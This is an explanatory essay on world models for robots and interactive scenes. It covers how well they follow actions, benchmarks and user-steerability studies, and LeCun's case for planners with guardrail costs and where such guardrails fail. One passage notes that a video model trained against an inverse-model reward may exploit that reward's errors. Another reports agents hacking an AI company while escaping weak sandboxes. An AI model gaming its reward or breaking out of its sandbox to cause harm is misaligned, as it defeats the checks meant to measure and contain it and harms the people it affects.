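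Most internet video has no robot logs or key presses, but a model can learn latent actions from it. One network compares two successive frames and outputs a short code, and a second network predicts the later frame from the earlier frame and the code. To reduce the prediction error, the code has to carry information about the later frame that is missing from the earlier one. The code must be short because a long one could store the whole next frame. A choice among eight codes, for example, carries only three bits. After training, a user can choose codes directly, or developers can use a small labelled dataset to learn which code corresponds to which real command.

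A latent action may represent something an agent cannot do. If the wind opens a door in the training clips, a code may come to mean "the door opens". Choosing that code opens the door without anyone touching it, so the model's reachable set includes an event that the agent cannot cause.

### Why frames can look right when the action has no effect

Suppose a robot's actions affect 2% of the pixels in a video, and the earlier frames account for 90% of the variation in those actions, because an arm that has started reaching usually continues. A model that ignores the actions then misses only 10% of the variation in those pixels. If all pixels vary equally, this is 0.2% of the total variance, and flickering light could easily contribute more. Training to predict frames therefore does little to make the model use the actions. Li, Fei and colleagues described the same problem in *Dueling World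 Models*.

Common measures of video quality do not reveal this failure. *WorldGym* (2025), which uses a world model to evaluate robot policies, points out that these measures don't capture how a generated video responds to fine-grained actions. *WorldReward* (2026) similarly notes that models trained on human preferences between images or videos assess how a video looks but not whether it follows the commands.

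### Three ways to measure action-following

One method uses an inverse model, which is trained on real video to infer which action led from one frame to the next. Researchers apply it to generated video and compare the inferred actions with the ones they requested. The inverse model also makes mistakes, so if it recovers 90% of actions from real video and 80% from generated video, at least some of the 20% failure rate comes from the inverse model. *What Limits Cross-Task Generalization in World Action Models?* (2026) therefore first checks its inverse model on images from the dataset and on replays of recorded actions.

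Inverse models also tend to measure the robot's movement better than its effect on objects. *EVA* (2026) trains a video model with a frozen inverse model as the reward. People then rated videos for 210 prompts not used in training. The plausibility of the arm's movement improved by 20.9%, the plausibility of contacts and object motion improved slightly, and instruction following stayed about the same. Developers who train on such a reward also need a different inverse model for testing, because the video model may have learned to exploit the first one's mistakes.

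Another method generates two rollouts with the same starting point and random seed but changes one action, so any difference between the videos comes from that action. Researchers can compare this difference with the one caused by changing only the seed. If changing the action shifts the gripper by 1 pixel and changing the seed shifts it by 5, the user has little control. This test needs no real robot, but it measures only whether the action matters, so a model that swapped left and right would pass.

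The strictest way to test how closely a model follows actions is to give the same actions to the model and to a simulator or robot, then compare the results. *WorldGym* replays recorded actions in its world model and compares the generated video with the real one. If the world is deterministic and the model perfect, the two videos should be identical. But recorded actions mostly fit the scene, so a model could do well by predicting how such clips usually continue, even if it ignored the actions. Actions that conflict with what the scene suggests are a harder test.

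*Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video*, a survey from October 2026, describes MiraBench, a benchmark of this kind. In addition to action-following, it tests for optimism, or showing success after an action that should fail. For example, the gripper might close next to a cup and the video might show it lifting the cup. According to the survey, optimism misleads both training and evaluation of policies. It also adds states to the model's reachable set that the robot cannot reach, often the ones a planner is looking for.

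### Robot tests of V-JEPA 2-AC and Cosmos

Assran and colleagues tested V-JEPA 2-AC on robot arms in two laboratories absent from its training data. As with LeWorldModel, the planner used MPC to work towards a goal image, but it considered only actions of up to about 13 centimetres because larger ones are rare in that data.

In one test, the researchers varied the action while keeping the start and goal images fixed. The true movement between the images was 10 centimetres along one axis, but the model's prediction came closest to the goal for a movement of about 5 centimetres. They consider this a reasonable understanding of what actions do. It could also mean that the model doubles the effect of the action in this case. A planner that replans after each step can tolerate this error, because halving the remaining distance each time reduces it from 10 centimetres to 1.25 in three steps. A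 reachable set computed from a model with this error would be twice as wide as the real one. However, 10 centimetres along one axis is more than the planner tries in a single action, so the model may be more accurate for the smaller movements it does try.

Meta also fine-tuned Cosmos, Nvidia's video generator, on recordings from the same robot dataset and used it for planning. Octo, a third system, imitates recorded actions instead of planning. The table shows success rates from ten trials per task in each laboratory. All figures come from Meta, including those for Nvidia's competing model.

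| Task | Octo, both labs | V-JEPA 2-AC, both labs | V-JEPA 2-AC, lab 2 | Cosmos, lab 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% | 60% | 0% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% | 20% | 20% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% | 80% | 0% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% | 50% | 0% |

With only 62 hours of robot data, V-JEPA 2-AC follows actions well enough to move an arm to a chosen position in a new room. It is less reliable when the outcome depends on contact. Picking up and placing a box succeeded more often than grasping it, even though placing requires a grasp, so the success rates are rough. The planner also received two intermediate goal images in the pick-and-place tasks, so it never had to find the whole sequence by itself.

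The Cosmos results are weak evidence about how well Cosmos follows actions. Its planner compared only 80 candidates per round, against 800 for V-JEPA 2-AC, yet took 4 minutes per action, against 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2-AC. It also measured the distance to the goal in Cosmos's own latent space, and latent distance can be a poor guide even when the predictions are good. Assran and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, nobody had previously reported controlling a robot with Cosmos.

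V-JEPA 2-AC is also sensitive to camera position. An action such as "5 centimetres along x" is defined relative to the robot's base, and the model has to infer from the picture which way x points. If the base is out of view, the picture may not show this, and the same action could mean moving left or towards the camera. The researchers tried several camera positions by hand before choosing one that worked well.

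### Interactive worlds and their benchmarks

Genie 3, the successor to Genie 2, turns text into scenes that a user can navigate in real time. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) report in *Genie 3* that the model runs at 24 frames per second at 720p and that its scenes stay consistent for a few minutes. According to Google DeepMind's *Create your own worlds*, the model can't reproduce real places with perfect accuracy. These claims all come from the developer, and none of them measures how closely the scene follows the controls.

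*Project Genie* (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, 2026) announced a prototype for paying subscribers in the United States in January 2026. The following month, Ars Technica's *Waymo leverages Genie 3 to create a world model for self-driving cars* (2026) reported on a driving simulator based on Genie 3. Waymo intends to use it for training on situations its cars rarely or never encounter, such as snow on the Golden Gate Bridge. Following actions accurately matters more in this simulator than in a game, because a simulated car that brakes on snow should slide as far as a real one would. Accuracy is also harder to check, since there may be no recordings of real cars in the same situation.

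For an invented world there is no real counterpart to compare with. As with a chatbot, the model is itself the system that the user controls. A benchmark can still check whether the controls work as a user would expect. *WorldMark* (2026) borrows four measures from control engineering:

- direction accuracy, or whether the view moves the way the command says
- direction purity, or how little it moves along other axes
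- response latency, or how long it takes to react when the command changes
- motion stability, or how steadily it moves.

Earlier benchmarks often used a single path error, which can hide such differences. A model that reacts a second late and one that drifts sideways may both end a metre from the intended position. *WorldMark* measures each axis separately and finds that some models follow forward and sideways movement almost perfectly but barely respond to rotation. The models that react fastest are often the least stable. The model with the best visual quality comes last in both direction accuracy and latency for straight-line movement, so a viewer cannot judge from the look of a video whether its controls work.

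Tests with robot videos give similar results. *WorldArena* (2026) scores action-following separately and finds that general video models do best on perceptual quality, while models built for robots do better on interaction. Its leaderboard also combines 16 measures into one total. *Motubrain* (2026) reports that the robot model it introduces has the highest total, 63.77. This figure comes from the developers, and it does not measure how closely the model follows actions, because the total mixes controllability with image quality.

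### What a model can produce and what a user can get

Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, separate two reasons why a user may be disappointed with a generated image. Suppose the ideal image is worth 10 to the user, the best image the model can produce is worth 8, and the user ends up with one worth 5. The producibility gap is 10 - 8 = 2, which a better generator would reduce. The steerability gap is 8 - 5 = 3, which better controls would reduce. "Reachable" in the title refers to what users manage to get, not to reachability in control theory, so the experiment measures steerability.

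To isolate the steerability gap, researchers had a model generate an image, then showed it to a person and asked them to reproduce it with the same model. The model had already produced the target, so the producibility gap was zero. The study covered ten image generators, 277 participants and 554 target images, with five attempts for each target. Other people then judged the results.

The judges were dissatisfied with 60% of the attempts and very satisfied with 10%. The fifth attempt was closer to the target than the first in 62% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. Much of the improvement came from trying repeatedly rather than from learning how to steer. In a comparison, a language model rewrote the user's first prompt without seeing the target or any result. The best of its images achieved 52% of the human improvement with the same number of attempts and 87% with 20 attempts.

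Vafa and colleagues also asked whether a user's prompt better described the target image or the image it had produced. First prompts better described the target in 54% of cases, which the researchers interpret as a failure to follow the prompt. This is weak evidence on its own, because a model that reproduced every target perfectly would score 50%. The 62% figure for last prompts is more convincing.

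A smaller study with five language models gave similar results. Participants had to get a model to rewrite a headline into a target version without using the target's words. Judges were very satisfied with 17% of the results, and the last attempt was closer to the target than the first only about half the time.

Changing the controls helped in a further study with 500 participants and an older image generator, where users chose between their current image and two suggested variations instead of rewriting the prompt. With suggestions trained by reinforcement learning, the last image was closer to the target than the first in 74% of cases, compared with 55% with text prompts. Part of this gain may come from the option to keep the current image, since rewriting the prompt always produces a new image, which may be worse.

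The study did not include video models, but the same test would work for them. A researcher could generate a clip from a hidden sequence of actions, show it to a user and ask the user to reproduce it. Any failure would have to come from the controls or the user, because some sequence of actions is known to work. *GenCtrl* found a similar gap between what image models can generate and what users can get from them. The models could produce every level of colour saturation, but not on request.

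### LeCun's case for planning under explicit objectives

Yann LeCun, a co-author of *V-JEPA 2* who now runs AMI Labs, argues that agents that plan with a world model are steerable by construction. In his view, the language models behind today's agents output actions directly, without searching for ones that accomplish the task, so developers have to shape their behaviour through training. A planning agent searches for actions whose predicted outcome has a low cost. A user can therefore change its behaviour without retraining by changing the cost function. In slides for an April 2026 lecture titled *World Models*, LeCun adds "guardrail" costs for the states predicted along the way, so that the search avoids plans that would break a safety rule.

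LeCun has argued for several years that AI systems should be controllable and safe. In *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), he called for systems that are "steerable and safe", and in a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* he wanted them "controllable and safe by design", not by fine-tuning. Most recently, at an event in Seoul on 12 October 2026, he said that it is hard to constrain a language model completely through fine-tuning alone, and that objective-driven systems could check safety constraints before they act, according to 金融界's *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型，失控风险可通过工程技术控制* (2026). He conceded that this is not simple to build but considers it an engineering problem.

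The robot tests support the first half of the argument. The same V-JEPA 2-AC model carried out different tasks when only the goal pictures changed. The tests do not address the second half, because the planner minimized only the distance to the goal and had no guardrail. Its only restriction was a limit on the size of each action.

A guardrail can only evaluate predicted states. If the model predicts that a cup will stay upright after an action that would knock it over, the plan passes, and planners tend to favour plans with such errors. LeCun partly answers this objection in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), where he says that future systems should predict how reliable their predictions are. But he proposes this as a form of curiosity, in which the system tries the uncertain action and learns from the result. Near people or fragile objects, a guardrail has to avoid uncertain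 actions instead, as the UNISafe filter does by treating unfamiliar steps as failures.

The guardrail is also hard to write. It requires turning "do not hurt anyone" into a cost on latent states, and even the most accurate vision-language model that Tabbara and colleagues tested missed many failures in pictures. Even a correct cost may not be enough if the planner adds it to the task cost. If breaking a rule adds 5 to the total but lowers the task cost by 10, the plan with the lowest total breaks the rule. A hard constraint avoids this trade-off, but it protects the agent only as far as the plan looks ahead. The planner in the comparison with Cosmos looked one action ahead, and a spill from a bag of sweets can become unavoidable before any sweets fall out.

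An agent that reliably pursues its objective will also pursue a bad one. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, Forlini (2026) asked LeCun about incidents such as the July 2026 hack of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. LeCun replied that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and blamed badly designed sandboxes. If LeCun is right, the agents caused harm while following their instructions. Explicit objectives would make such instructions easier to inspect, but someone would still have to notice what the instructions leave out.

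### Formal properties at this size

The evidence in these works consists of robot trials, benchmark scores and user studies. None of them proves a bound on the reachable set or the prediction error of a large video model. According to the October 2026 survey, current tests of persistence and action-following score decoded video, and no matching tests measure drift and goal reachability in models that predict latent states.

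The methods that produced bounds for small networks do not extend easily to this scale. V-JEPA 2-AC represents each frame with 16 × 16 × 1,408 numbers, or about 360,000. DiffReach would need about the square of that, or 130 billion numbers, for each set. At four bytes per number, each set would take up about 520 gigabytes. The predictor also has about 15,000 times as many parameters as the largest learned planning model that Shen and Chou tested, and many of its operations would loosen the bounds further.

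Statistical guarantees are feasible because *GenCtrl*'s method needs only a model's outputs. Its formality example required 10,260 samples. At the planning speeds that Meta reports, V-JEPA 2-AC makes a one-step prediction in about 2 milliseconds and Cosmos in about 0.3 seconds, so 10,260 predictions would take about 20 seconds with V-JEPA 2-AC and 51 minutes with Cosmos. Researchers would still need a reliable way to read an outcome, such as the position of a cup, from the latent state or the frames. The guarantees would hold only for the model and the sampled actions, not for a real robot.

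Limiting the size of each action bounds how far the gripper can move, regardless of the network. If each action moves the gripper by at most 13 centimetres and the arm's controller stays within this limit, the gripper is within 13H centimetres of its start after H actions. For the 18 actions of a pick-and-place task, that is 2.3 metres, which is farther than the arm can reach. The bound also covers only the gripper, not where a cup may roll after the gripper knocks it over.
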